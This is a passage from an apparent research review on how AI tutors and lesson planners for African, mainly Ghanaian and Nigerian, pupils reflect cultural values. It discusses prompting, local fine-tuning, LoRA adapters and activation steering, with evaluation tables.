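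Even an unexplained loss would not prove that the model's worldview had changed, because, as Tonja and colleagues suggest, a model may have learned a cultural fact in English but fail to retrieve it when the question is in an African language. To measure worldview, researchers need questions with more than one defensible answer. For instance, a pupil might ask how to tell her uncle that she does not want the career he has chosen for her. Researchers could ask an AI tutor this many times in English, in Yoruba, and in English with a note that the pupil lives in Ibadan. None of the versions would mention Yoruba customs.

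A translator would then put all the answers into one language, so that the Yoruba-speaking markers could not easily tell which version each came from. The markers would record whether the advice began with the pupil's wishes or with the respect she owes her uncle. If the Yoruba answers differed from both sets of English answers, and the tutor had done well on the control questions, the language would probably have changed what the tutor treats as normal. If they resembled the English answers that took account of Ibadan, writing in Yoruba would probably have only signalled where the pupil came from, and a line in the system prompt could do the same.

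## Ghanaian lesson planners and what instructions can change

Several Ghanaian teaching tools depend on instructions in a system prompt, and adding a line to one takes almost no effort. Asamoah (2025), in *Ghana Charts a Bold Path for Ethical AI in Education*, describes a teacher at a senior high school outside Takoradi who used an app to generate a full lesson plan for the new curriculum within minutes. She told her colleagues that it would have taken her hours. The examples and assumptions in such a plan can come from the model's training, the app's instructions, documents its makers supplied or what the teacher typed, and a ministry that wants to change them needs to know which of these they came from.

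### A planner that asks before it writes

The Culturally Responsive Lesson Planner is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with standing instructions and sometimes extra files. Matthew Nyaaba, who also led the tests of chatbots' answers about the seasons in Ghana, developed it with Xiaoming Zhai at the University of Georgia in the United States. The planner asks the teacher about the pupils' language, community and culture before writing a lesson, while ordinary ChatGPT usually writes one as soon as someone requests it.

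Suppose a teacher in Daffiama-Bussie-Issa, a district in Ghana's Upper West Region, needs a lesson on design in nature and in man-made objects. The planner would ask for the subject, grade and topic, then ask about the school's location, the pupils' language and local objects or customs that the lesson could use. It would summarise the answers and wait for the teacher to confirm or correct them before writing the plan, which the teacher could edit. This order comes from *GenAITEd Ghana*, which describes a later tool that borrows the method.

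*Human Experts' Evaluation of Generative AI for Contextualizing STEAM Education* (Nyaaba, Nabang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a one-hour lesson plan that the tool wrote for 45 pupils aged 13 to 16 in this district. Pupils study leaves, woven baskets, engraved calabashes and pictures of Dagaare weaving, pottery and architecture, then make their own design. The national plan for the same topic relies on generic pictures of birds, trees and landscapes, some of them from Pinterest.

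A computing lesson for Dagbani speakers, further east, shows a bigger change. In Ghana's standard plan, information security is something organisations do, and pupils research its three principles: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The planner's version begins by asking whether pupils have ever seen someone tell another person their mobile money PIN. Its example for integrity is someone changing a pupil's marks, and its example for availability is the attendance file being locked in the headteacher's drawer. These pupils' families could lose money by sharing a PIN, so the mobile money example makes the lesson more useful as well as more familiar.

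However, the lesson's view of privacy stayed the same. A lesson that examined this view might discuss a grandmother who cannot read her phone's menu and needs a grandchild to enter her PIN. The Dagbani is also weak in places. In one question, pupils must say whether they know what "confidentiali" means, which is the English word "confidential" with a vowel added.

### What four experts thought of the plans

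To evaluate the planner, Nyaaba and his co-authors recruited four experts who had over five years' experience in their fields and knew Ghanaian languages and schools. Each took one subject, chose a standard lesson plan from Ghana's National Council for Curriculum and Assessment, and used the planner to generate a plan on the same topic. The experts rated the generated plans on 25 items, five in each of five domains, and wrote comments comparing them with the standard plans. The table gives the average rating in each domain.

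| Domain | Computing | Science | Creative arts | Mathematics | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher agency | 3.2 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.60 |
| Contextual relevance | 3.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.40 |
| Bias awareness | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.05 |
| Linguistic responsiveness | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| Cultural representation | 2.4 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.25 |

The scale's maximum is unclear. Nyaaba and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 3, but many of the individual ratings are 4. *Human Experts’ Evaluation of Generative AI’s Potential to Contextualize STEAM Education*, a conference summary of what appears to be the same evaluation, mentions a five-point scale and gives teacher agency 4.60, exactly one point more than Nyaaba and colleagues report. Perhaps one version counted from 0 to 4 and the other from 1 to 5. But the summary's next figure, 4.53, is not one point above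 any of the other averages, so the order of the domains is more trustworthy than the numbers.

Teacher agency ranked first, but it mostly measures how easily a teacher can customise and revise the plan, and almost any editable plan would score well on that. All four plans also scored 4 for matching the curriculum, which is unsurprising because the experts started from curriculum topics.

Cultural representation is the domain closest to worldview. Its items include whether a plan affirms different identities, gives examples from several cultures and questions the norms of a single culture. The mathematics plan got 0 for questioning norms and only 1 for avoiding stereotypes. The planner may handle mathematics badly, or the mathematics expert may have marked severely. With only one expert per subject, it's impossible to tell which.

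The written comments were mostly favourable. The experts found the standard plans generic and liked the planner's clear objectives, group work, cheap local materials and assessments in two languages. They also had serious criticisms. One wrote that "most of the translations are not accurate", and another that pupils who did not speak the chosen local language were still left out. One thought the plans were insensitive to stereotypes. The standard plans also covered national priorities such as inclusion and sustainability more systematically.

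### The missing comparison

None of the experts rated a plan the same model had written without the planner's instructions, so the study cannot show what the instructions added. Ordinary ChatGPT might also have produced the mobile money lesson if the expert had typed "for a class of Dagbani speakers in northern Ghana".

The comparison with the standard plans does not fill this gap. A national plan has to serve every district, while the planner wrote for a specific one. A fairer comparison would be with a lesson that a good teacher in that district adapted from the national plan. The experts also scored only the planner's lessons, which they had generated themselves, and both of the tool's developers are among the authors.

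Two earlier comparisons did include a model without the special instructions. Nyaaba and Zhai compared a lesson from the planner with one from ordinary GPT, and the planner's lesson was better on cultural relevance, accuracy and fit with the curriculum. But the comparison covered only one grade 7 science topic in the Ashanti Region and had little expert review.

The other comparison, in *Generative AI for Culturally Responsive Science Assessment* (2024), tested a related tool that writes science questions. The researchers used it and ordinary GPT-4o to write questions about predators and prey for pupils in Ghana, the United States and China. GPT-4o mostly generated instructions for the user to think of a familiar predator and its prey. The customised tool wrote separate questions for each country, with key words in Akan for Ghana and in Mandarin for China. But it also had uploaded files and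 a longer conversation with the user, so its instructions may not explain the whole difference.

More local detail was not always more accurate, either. For Ghana, the tool chose lions and antelopes, although few Ghanaian pupils have seen a lion outside a zoo or a picture. A hawk taking a chick would be familiar to far more of them. The lion example comes close to generalising about all of Africa. Akan is also not the home language of most pupils in Tamale or Ho. The researchers acknowledge that the tool treated each country as culturally uniform and recommend giving it more information about the pupils.

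To find out what each ingredient adds, researchers could generate plans for twenty topics in four ways, using the same model throughout:

- a one-line request;
- the same request plus the school's location, language and class size;
- the planner's instructions and questions, with the same details about the school;
- the planner's instructions and questions, those details and the curriculum documents.

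Teachers from the district would then mark all eighty plans without knowing how each one was made. If the first two sets of plans differed as much as the first and third, the teacher's information would account for most of the difference, and the planner would mainly serve as a reminder to supply it. Hiding the plans' origin should be possible. *GenAITEd Ghana* cites research on music lessons in which teachers struggled to tell AI plans from human ones but still rated the human ones higher.

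### Instructions and documents in two other tools

Nyaaba has also worked on two tools for Ghana's trainee teachers that combine instructions with supplied documents. GenAITEd Ghana is a prototype for the country's colleges of education. *Glocalizing Generative AI in Education for the Global South* (Nyaaba, 2025) describes the other, a custom GPT called the 21st Century Teacher Educator. Bagabaga College of Education in Tamale launched it at a training event for about 250 students in March 2025.

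| What an answer needs | GenAITEd Ghana | 21st Century Teacher Educator |
|---|---|---|
| Topics and objectives | Documents: the national school curriculum, from which the software picks the relevant entry | Documents: the four-year degree curriculum, course outlines, lecture notes, past questions and teaching practice handbooks |
| Limits and tone | Instructions on the assistant's role, ethical limits and manner | Instructions to put the supplied materials before the web |
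| Order of the conversation | Instructions to ask, summarise and confirm before answering | Instructions to ask for the student's college, year, programme and semester |
| Local examples and languages | Instructions request them, but the model mostly has to supply them | Instructions request them, but the model mostly has to supply them |

When a user asks GenAITEd Ghana a question, the software finds the matching curriculum entry and inserts it into a template that also calls for Ghanaian names, scenarios and proverbs. It sends the resulting text to a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The curriculum entry can stop the model from teaching the wrong topic, but it does not contain a suitable Dagbani proverb. If the model has not learned one in training, it may make one up.

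The 21st Century Teacher Educator has made mistakes of this kind. Nyaaba reports that it sometimes invented content in Ghanaian languages that have little written text online. In one published example, a student in Gambaga, in the North East Region, asks for help with teaching children to blend sounds into words. The tool uses Mampruli, the main local language, and includes familiar words such as *bua*, "goat". But it also gives t, a, m and a as the sounds that make the city name "Tamale", leaving out the l and e.

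The tool's lecture notes are another example of how hard it can be to trace an assumption to its source. They divide children into visual, auditory, reading and "kinesthetic" learners, although reviews of research have found little evidence that teaching to such styles helps. In the notes' local example, a child from a farming community may struggle with reading but excel at hands-on activities. One practice question is about what a child "from a farming background" may be good at, and the answer implied by the notes is hands-on activities, not writing essays. A trainee who learns this may expect less of farmers' children.

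The stereotype might come from the uploaded lecture notes, the model itself, or the way the model responds to the instruction to use Ghanaian examples. Nyaaba could find out by generating the same notes again, first without the uploaded files and then without the instruction. If the uploaded notes are the source, the college should correct them rather than rely on a better system prompt.

Instructions can also convey a view of authority. GenAITEd Ghana lets lecturers create assistants in their own style, and one of them, "Mr. Nabang", imitates the respectful way elders guide young people. Trainees may find this natural and reassuring. They may also be less willing to contradict an assistant that sounds like an elder when it makes a mistake, such as getting a Mampruli word wrong.

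Five teacher-education experts evaluated GenAITEd Ghana by watching a recorded demonstration and filling in a questionnaire. All five thought that the tool suited Ghana and fitted the curriculum. They did not compare its answers with those of the same model without the instructions or the documents, so the evaluation does not show whether either of these made the answers more suitable.

### Country prompts on four newer models

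Wedgwood and colleagues isolate the effect of a short instruction much better, because they asked the same models the same survey questions with and without naming a country. They did this for thirteen countries, including Kenya, Egypt and Morocco, and named each country in three ways, as in "I am from Kenya", "Answer as if you are from Kenya" and "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"

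They measured how far each answer was from those of the people surveyed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compared this gap with the gap for the model's answer to the plain question in English. The table shows how much the gap shrank on average across all thirteen countries, with negative numbers where it grew.

| Model | User is from the country | Model answers as if from there | Model predicts someone's answer |
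|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

GPT-5.4 started with a gap of 0.343. Asking it to predict someone's answer narrowed the gap by about a fifth, while telling it where the user came from narrowed it by only 2 per cent. Some gap would remain with any prompt, because each model gave one answer and the people surveyed disagreed with each other.

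Prediction worked comparatively well for the African countries, and Egypt and Kenya were consistently among those it helped most. For Egypt, Morocco and Jordan together, it shrank the gap by 0.121 with Gemini, 0.114 with GPT-5.4, 0.088 with Qwen and 0.036 with Claude. Each reduction was larger than that model's average across the thirteen countries. Jordan had the largest reduction of any country with three of the models, so the figures for Egypt and Morocco alone are probably somewhat lower.

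Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that prompts work best where a country differs from the English-speaking default in large and well-known ways. Egyptians are more religious than the models' default answers imply, so even a crude adjustment moves the answers in the right direction. For the United States, Britain and Canada, where the models needed only small corrections, prediction made Qwen's answers worse.

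The prompts helped little, and sometimes did harm, on questions about trust, elections and holding corrupt officials to account. With Qwen, prediction slightly increased the average gap across the trust questions and across the democracy questions. GPT-5.4 also predicted that Moroccans would be less optimistic about science and technology than the world average, when they were slightly more optimistic. A science tutor that made the same assumption might try to overcome a suspicion of science that its pupils did not have.

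A sentence such as "the pupil is Kenyan" in a system prompt is closest to the wording that helped GPT-5.4 least. A tutor's maker could instead have the model predict what families in the pupil's area are likely to think, without showing the pupil, and then answer with those views in mind. Nobody seems to have tested this with pupils' questions. The tutor shouldn't simply repeat the predicted opinion, for the reasons that apply to Rudo's question about marriage.

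System prompts usually also give the model a job, such as "You are a patient mathematics tutor", and job titles are not culturally neutral. For *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Eren, Brennen and colleagues had five openly available models answer ten survey questions as people in 234 occupations. The answers mostly fell in a Western-leaning area of Inglehart and Welzel's map of values, and those for jobs in education research and design were close to Protestant Europe. The answers came nearest to the group of African and Islamic countries when the models played roles such as police officers, judges and religious leaders. Eren and colleagues did not combine occupations with countries, so it is unknown whether "a Ghanaian tutor" would sound more like a Ghanaian or like the models' idea of a tutor.

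### One history question under three instructions

The invented example below illustrates how an instruction might change a lesson, which survey questions do not show. A junior high school pupil asks, "How did trade with Europeans change the Gold Coast?" No model wrote the answers, but the historians are real. Kwame Daaku was a Ghanaian historian of trade and politics on the seventeenth- and early eighteenth-century Gold Coast, and Walter Rodney was the Guyanese historian whose theory the chatbots in the South African audit left out.

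| Instruction | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| None | The Portuguese arrived in 1471 and built Elmina Castle in 1482. Europeans brought guns, cloth and Christianity, and took gold and later enslaved people. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. |
| "You are a tutor for Ghanaian pupils." | Akwaaba! Imagine Ama selling kente in Kumasi when a visitor offers her something new. That is how trade began on our coast in 1471. Europeans brought guns, cloth and Christianity, and took gold and later enslaved people. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807. |
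| "Present one Ghanaian and one foreign explanation, name who holds each, and say where they differ." | Historians disagree about how much control Africans had. Kwame Daaku showed how African merchants such as John Kabes of Komenda grew powerful by dealing with rival European companies. Walter Rodney argued that the trade took away workers and held back Africa's own industries. |

The second instruction added only surface localisation: the greeting, Ama, the kente, Kumasi and the words "our coast". Europeans still do almost everything in the story, and the story still ends with a decision in London. The friendly market scene may even make the answer worse, because it introduces a trade in human beings as a pleasant exchange between strangers.

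The third answer has fewer Ghanaian details but a different explanation. In it, Africans make decisions, and the pupil learns that the results are disputed. It also shows that "Ghanaian" and "foreign" are poor labels for political positions, since the foreign historian is the harsher critic of Europe.

This answer also has gaps. A pupil in Tamale might notice that it does not mention the northern communities that slave raiders attacked. A history teacher could add the work of Akosua Perbi, a Ghanaian historian who has written about slavery within Ghana. The pupil still needs the dates for the examination, so the instruction should require the basic facts first.

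A real model might give a more thoughtful response to the second instruction than this one. With the third, it might also attribute to Daaku something he never wrote. The tutor's makers could reduce that risk by supplying short passages from each historian, chosen by Ghanaian history teachers. This would again combine an instruction with documents.

### The case for and against prompts

Prompts are worth using because they can change which country a model defaults to and whose explanation it gives first. They work less well when the model lacks the information the prompt calls for.

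There is good evidence that instructions can change a model's defaults. Tests by Arif and colleagues and by Tao and colleagues showed that naming the country usually brings a model's answers closer to local ones. This requires no training, and an official can change a sentence in the instructions in a minute, whereas a new edition of a textbook takes years.

Prompts are also easier to inspect than a model's training. In GenAITEd Ghana, separate files hold the general rules, the adjustments for grade and local culture, and the instructions for searching the web. A curriculum officer could read the file on local culture, see that it calls for Twi proverbs, and ask why pupils in Wa should get them. Pupils and parents usually cannot see such files, so a ministry would have to publish them. A school that uses an ordinary chatbot app may be unable to see the maker's system prompt.

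Teachers can write instructions too, though they may need help with the harder parts. *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026) examined the system prompts of 214 chatbots that educators built after a training course. Most prompts covered the parts in the course's template, such as the chatbot's role, context and limits, but only 31 per cent included a worked example for the chatbot to imitate. For a history tutor, a model answer on the Gold Coast trade would probably show what the teacher wants more clearly than the instruction "be culturally responsive".

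Telling a model to be local also risks stereotypes. It encourages the model to add something recognisably Ghanaian, whether or not it is true or useful, as the lions and perhaps the farmer's child show. Wedgwood and colleagues cite earlier research in which naming a country led models to justify their answers with stereotypes. An instruction can forbid stereotypes, but someone who knows the community still has to read a sample of the answers.

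Missing knowledge is harder to fix with instructions. Telling a model to use Dagbani did not make its translations accurate, and the personas in the Igbo test did not consistently improve the models' answers. A newer model may help more than better instructions. Nyaaba cites a comparison on a Taiwanese medical examination in which custom GPTs scored higher than GPT-4 but lower than the newer GPT-4o. For a small language such as Mampruli, a ministry could supply a glossary that local teachers have checked and tell the tutor to use English for anything the glossary doesn't cover.

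A model may also follow an instruction less closely as a conversation goes on. In 2024 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their system prompts within eight rounds of conversation. Conversations in Google's trial in Sierra Leone averaged about fifteen messages, or seven to eight rounds if pupil and tutor took turns, so such drift could affect an ordinary lesson. Both models are old, however, and newer ones may follow their instructions for longer.

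The evaluations of the Ghanaian tools did not measure whether instructions fade over a long conversation, and the survey studies asked the models only single questions. GenAITEd Ghana builds a new prompt for each question, which may keep its instructions from fading. A developer could check by asking about the Gold Coast trade at the start of a conversation and again after twenty messages about algebra, and seeing whether the second answer still mentions Daaku and Rodney.

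## Local fine-tuning and steering

A system prompt cannot teach a model Mampruli, and its influence may fade during a long lesson. Changing the model itself might solve both problems. A developer can train it further on local material, or use steering, which alters its internal calculations while it writes. Steering and most kinds of further training require downloadable weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Developers can download the weights of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, but not those of the model behind the Gemini app that pupils used in Port Loko.

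"Local training" can mean three kinds of work, and each should change something different.

| Training material | Example | What it should change | What it may not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in African languages | Yoruba news articles | How well the model reads and writes Yoruba, and what it knows about the events in the articles | The advice it gives |
| Example answers written locally | A Nigerian teacher's replies to pupils | Tone, choice of examples and what an answer puts first | Knowledge of subjects outside the examples |
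| Survey answers or norms | How Kenyan adults answered a question about obedience | Answers to similar questions | Longer explanations and conversations |

Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Jinnai in which a model fine-tuned on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms outperformed one fine-tuned on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. A developer could therefore spend a lot of money on Yoruba text and improve a model's Yoruba without changing its advice.

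### More text in twenty African languages

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on about 26 billion more tokens (words or parts of words). Most of this was web text in twenty African languages, including Swahili, Hausa, Igbo and Zulu. Some languages had too little text. The researchers found only 258 million tokens of Yoruba, for example, so they repeated that text about four times in training. They also included English, French, Portuguese and Arabic, so that the models would keep their ability in those languages, along with code and mathematics.

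The data also contained English web pages on ten subjects, including history, politics, food and education, which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 translated into 17 of the African languages. Translated material made up only about 1 per cent of the total. But a history page written for readers in Ohio has much the same outlook after it is translated into Yoruba, so text in Yoruba does not necessarily reflect a Yoruba point of view.

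The training greatly improved the models' skills in African languages. Across seven tests, the largest Qwen model's average score rose from 40.3 to 63.6, putting it ahead of a Google model about twice its size. Its English score fell from 83.4 to 79.9. Most of the improvement was limited to the languages in the training text. In a further experiment with a newer Qwen model, training on the twenty languages did not improve the average score for Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof, which was 32.3 before and 32.0 after. The average rose to 48.6 only when the researchers added text in those languages. A school in Kumasi therefore could not expect a model trained on Yoruba and Igbo to become much better at Twi.

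The seven tests covered translation, mathematics, general knowledge, reading, logical inference, and sorting texts by topic and purpose. None measured values, norms or advice. Better language skills did not bring much cultural knowledge either, at least in Igbo. When Uzor and colleagues tested the same Qwen model, it explained Igbo customs poorly.

### A language tutor built from dictionaries

Yu and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions, and name the shortage of good African example answers as an obstacle to using such models. *AFRILANGTUTOR* tried to get around this shortage with dictionaries, which exist for many languages that have little other text. The researchers collected 194,792 entries for ten African languages, and native speakers checked them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used the entries to write 37,695 conversations between a learner and a tutor.

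The researchers also made 31,034 pairs of better and worse answers. Gemini wrote the better ones, and small Llama and Gemma models wrote the worse ones. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama and one Gemma model on the conversations, then trained them to prefer the better answers. GPT-5.2 marked the results out of 100. Llama's average rose from 58.5 to 69.9 and Gemma's from 59.9 to 65.9.

The lessons are in English and meant for English speakers starting to learn Yoruba or Zulu, not children who already speak those languages. The words came from African dictionaries, but the explanations, encouragement and cultural notes came from Gemini, an American model. Native speakers checked 100 samples per language, which can catch errors, but they did not write the lessons. The new tutors have probably learned to praise pupils the way Gemini does.

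*AFRILANGTUTOR* did not measure values. One of its four marking criteria, "linguistic and cultural accuracy", combines grammar with cultural conventions such as respectful forms of address, so a tutor could gain marks for correct verbs even if it greeted elders disrespectfully.

The models from *AfriqueLLM* did poorly as tutors, averaging between 32 and 41 in the same marking, while a much smaller ordinary Llama model scored 51. *AFRILANGTUTOR* suggests that training on code, mathematics and African-language text prepared them poorly for lessons in English. A simpler explanation may be that they had never learned to follow instructions. *AFRILANGTUTOR* describes every model in the comparison as instruction-tuned, but *AfriqueLLM* says its models were not. Either way, a ministry that paid only for training on more African text would still need to turn the resulting model into a tutor.

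### Six models built for India

Neither African project tested whether local training changes a model's outlook, but a study of India did. *Fluent but Foreign* (2026), by Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, compared six models built for Indian languages with six general ones, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Gemma. They tested values with survey questions and practices with questions about customs and etiquette.

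The Indian-language models matched Indian views no better than the general models did. When the prompt named no country, all six models were further from the average Indian on Inglehart and Welzel's map of values than the average American was. On 94 questions that Indians and Americans answer differently, three of the six leaned towards American opinion and none leaned clearly towards Indian opinion.

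The researchers also compared four of the six models with the general models they were based on, to see what the Indian training had changed. The table shows the percentage of 46 questions about Indian customs that each model answered correctly.

| General model | Indian-language model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra | 57 | 45 |
| Llama 2 7B | Airavata | 57 | 52 |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta | 50 | 53 |
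| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M | 81 | 79 |

Accuracy fell most on etiquette. When the questions named only the country, the general Mistral model answered 61 per cent of the Indian ones correctly, and Sarvam-M, which is built on it, answered 35 per cent correctly. One question describes Emily passing the salt with only her left hand at a friend's house in India. Mistral correctly labelled this rude, but Sarvam-M labelled it acceptable.

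Developers often start from a raw model that only predicts text, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the results with versions that Meta, Google or Mistral had already trained to follow instructions. Some of the losses may therefore reflect poorer instruction training rather than the Indian material. Even so, the Indian training did not produce the improvement its developers might have hoped for.

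A writing experiment found similar problems in free text. In it, 115 Indian adults wrote short pieces, most with suggestions from either GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. For foods and public figures, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. The model usually suggested Diwali as a festival, but it proposed a barbecue to someone writing about India's Independence Day. When the system prompt identified the user as Indian, every first suggestion was Indian, but the descriptions still read like a travel brochure, with "spices that tell a story".

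Agarwal and colleagues think the main cause is the imbalance in training data. Web text written mostly by Westerners shapes the general models, and the Indian training that follows is small or translated. The makers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra all machine-translated example answers from English and added only limited material written in Hindi, such as 6,000 how-to articles. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by training the same model once on translated text and once on original text. Krutrim is harder to explain this way, because an Indian company seems to have trained it from scratch, yet it leaned strongly towards American opinion. It may have learned from much the same web text as the other models.

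The problem of translated and machine-written examples clearly applies to Africa. Yoruba also has much less text than Hindi, so it would be harder to outweigh what a model had already learned. But fine-tuning on a small set of examples differs from the much longer training in *AfriqueLLM*, whose effect on values nobody has measured. The Indian models were fairly small, and larger ones may lose less. A ministry should not assume that a Nigerian model will have Nigerian values, or rule it out.

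An education ministry should decide whether it wants its tutor to match public opinion on every question. In one survey, 53 per cent of Indians said that military rule would be a good way to govern, while the Indian model Sarvam-M almost always answered "very bad". The comparison counts this as a failure to match Indian opinion, but few education ministries would want a tutor that endorses military rule.

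### Training on survey answers

Training directly on survey answers avoids the translation problem, because the answers come from the people the model is supposed to match. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. A model stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers. Full fine-tuning can change every number, while LoRA leaves the tables alone and learns a small addition to some of them:

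new table = original table + 2 × (B × A)

If the original has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. In this study's set-up, B would have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A would have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Multiplying them produces a table as large as the original, but the developer trains and stores only 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many. The 2 is a setting for how strongly the addition counts. The result is a small file, called an adapter, that a developer can attach to the model or remove.

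Czolgowski and Iyasele divided people from the United States, Slovakia and China into 63 groups by sex, age and education. They told Google's Gemma, the Polish model Bielik and the Chinese model Qwen to answer as a member of each group. Slovaks stood in for Poles because the latest complete World Values Survey has no Polish answers. The only test question was how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers measured the mismatch between the models' answers and the survey's with the Wasserstein distance, scaled so that 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

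No model matched its home country best. Qwen did worst on Chinese people, mostly answering 7 or 8, although 52 per cent of the Chinese respondents had answered 1.

The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik on the five groups it matched worst, all Americans aged 18 to 64. The 1,180 training examples paired 236 survey questions with the most common answer in each group. The researchers left out everything about religion so that the model could not memorise the answer to the test question. Training took under 14 minutes on one chip, and the average mismatch for the five groups fell by 16.8 per cent.

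The training also worsened the match for some other groups. The mismatch rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, by 50 per cent on average, but fell for 20 of the 23 Slovak ones. Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all American before the training. Afterwards they were all Chinese, and four were aged 65 or over. The average across all the groups outside the training did not show this shift, because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

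Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the adapter pushed everyone's answers upwards, which suited religious Americans and Slovaks but not secular Chinese people. They also believe Bielik learned something general about how the American groups think, but the upward push could explain that result too. Before the training, Bielik answered 5 about 90 per cent of the time for one group of American men, so almost anything that raised its answers would have helped. Shuffling the answers among the training questions and repeating the experiment would show whether the content of the questions and answers mattered.

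The method also failed on Qwen. Training on five groups of Chinese men increased the mismatch for those same men by an average of 13.9 per cent. Qwen was a smaller model, and its earlier training may have discouraged answers that seemed dismissive of religion, but the experiment tested neither explanation.

A Nigerian developer could run into the same problem within one country. An adapter trained on the answers of churchgoing adults in Enugu might make a tutor less suitable for Muslim pupils in Kano, even if the national average improved. The developer could train a separate adapter for each group. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an earlier project, OpinionGPT, that trained eleven adapters and let users choose between them. With separate adapters, a school would have to decide which one to give a Hausa-speaking Muslim child in Enugu, and might choose the wrong one if it guessed from the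 child's name.

Training can also use conversations instead of survey answers. *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models* (Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych, 2025) used a large Llama model to generate both sides of everyday conversations set in five countries, none of them African. It then trained smaller models on the conversations and on notes about what each speaker intended. This reduced the gap between one Llama model's survey answers and those of real people from 0.60 to 0.51, where 0 is a perfect match, but slightly widened it for a similar-sized Qwen model. Because a model invented the conversations, the smaller models learned that model's portrayal of Mexico or Japan. Recordings of real conversations between Ghanaian teachers and pupils, used with permission, would avoid that problem.

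### The missing African experiment

No published study seems to have fine-tuned a model on the values or norms of an African community and then examined its free-text answers. The closest study, on safety, is *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which fine-tuned a Qwen model to refuse harmful requests in Hausa and tested it on 500 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. The original model's high refusal rate made it seem very safe but reflected its weak command of Hausa, and the refusals themselves were poorly written. Fine-tuning on example answers made the refusals more fluent and better targeted. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers improved the targeting again but made the Hausa much worse.

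Knowing when to refuse a dangerous request is a small part of a worldview, but the study is a useful warning because counting refusals alone would have given the wrong result. Similarly, counting how often a tutor mentions elders would not show whether it writes about them sensibly.

Suitable training material is beginning to appear. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) contains safety rules and conversations based on questions from African experts. It uses them to test existing models that filter harmful content, and leaves fine-tuning to later work.

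In a small first experiment, Yoruba-speaking teachers could write 1,000 answers to pupils' questions about family, work, religion and money, and other teachers could write 200 new test questions. Researchers would compare four versions of one model: the original, the original with a good system prompt, one fine-tuned on the teachers' answers, and one fine-tuned on 1,000 American answers translated into Yoruba. Markers would judge what each reply presented as normal, without knowing which version wrote it. The comparison with translated answers would separate the effect of local content from the effect of extra training in Yoruba. Igbo and Hausa speakers should also mark answers to their own pupils' questions, to check whether an improvement for Yoruba pupils had made the answers worse for Igbo or Hausa pupils.

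### Steering towards Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa

Steering does not need example answers, but it needs access to a model's internal states, the lists of numbers the model calculates while processing text. *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (Said and Shock, 2026) studied these states in Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model from Google.

Said and Shock first examined how the model represents nine African languages: Swahili, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Wolof, Hausa, Amharic, Somali and Songhai. They used Danish, Finnish and Quechua for comparison. Gemini translated the same 1,628 English sentences into each language. Half mentioned African cities, foods, landmarks or languages, and half mentioned Western ones. For each language, they averaged the model's states for the African sentences and subtracted the average for the Western ones. The result is a direction, a list of numbers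 that captures how the model separates the two sets.

They then measured how similar the directions were between languages, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. About a third of the way through the model's layers of calculation, the similarity averaged 0.75 between African languages and 0.35 between African and comparison languages. At most of the layers they examined, Yoruba and Igbo were closer to each other than to Hausa, which belongs to a different language family.

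The sentences concerned things such as cities and foods, not beliefs, so their similarity is not evidence of a shared African worldview inside the model. The similarity also varied a lot between layers. Errors or recurring patterns in Gemini's translations, which no independent speakers checked, could have made the African languages look more alike. A smaller analysis of another model, Aya Expanse, found a clear difference at only two of eleven layers. Said and Shock say their results do not establish a general space of meaning shared by all African languages.

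Their second experiment changed what the model wrote, using English only. For each of four countries, they took 200 pairs of sentences, one about the country's culture and one about a Western counterpart, and calculated a direction from the difference. While Gemma wrote, they added this direction to its internal state at one layer:

new state = original state + strength × direction

None of the forty test prompts named any of the four countries. In one, the model had to complete a sentence about the nickname of "this country's" national football team. Without steering, Gemma's answer was Australia's Socceroos. Steering with the four directions produced Nigeria's Super Eagles, Ghana's Black Stars, Kenya's Harambee Stars and South Africa's Bafana Bafana.

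To check that this was not just the effect of disturbing the model, Said and Shock also added random directions of the same strength. They used a word list and a Gemini model to identify which country each answer was about, and counted an answer if either method linked it to the right country.

| Country | Share with the country's direction | Share with random directions | Difference | Share when both judges had to agree |
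|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| South Africa | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Ghana | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Kenya | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

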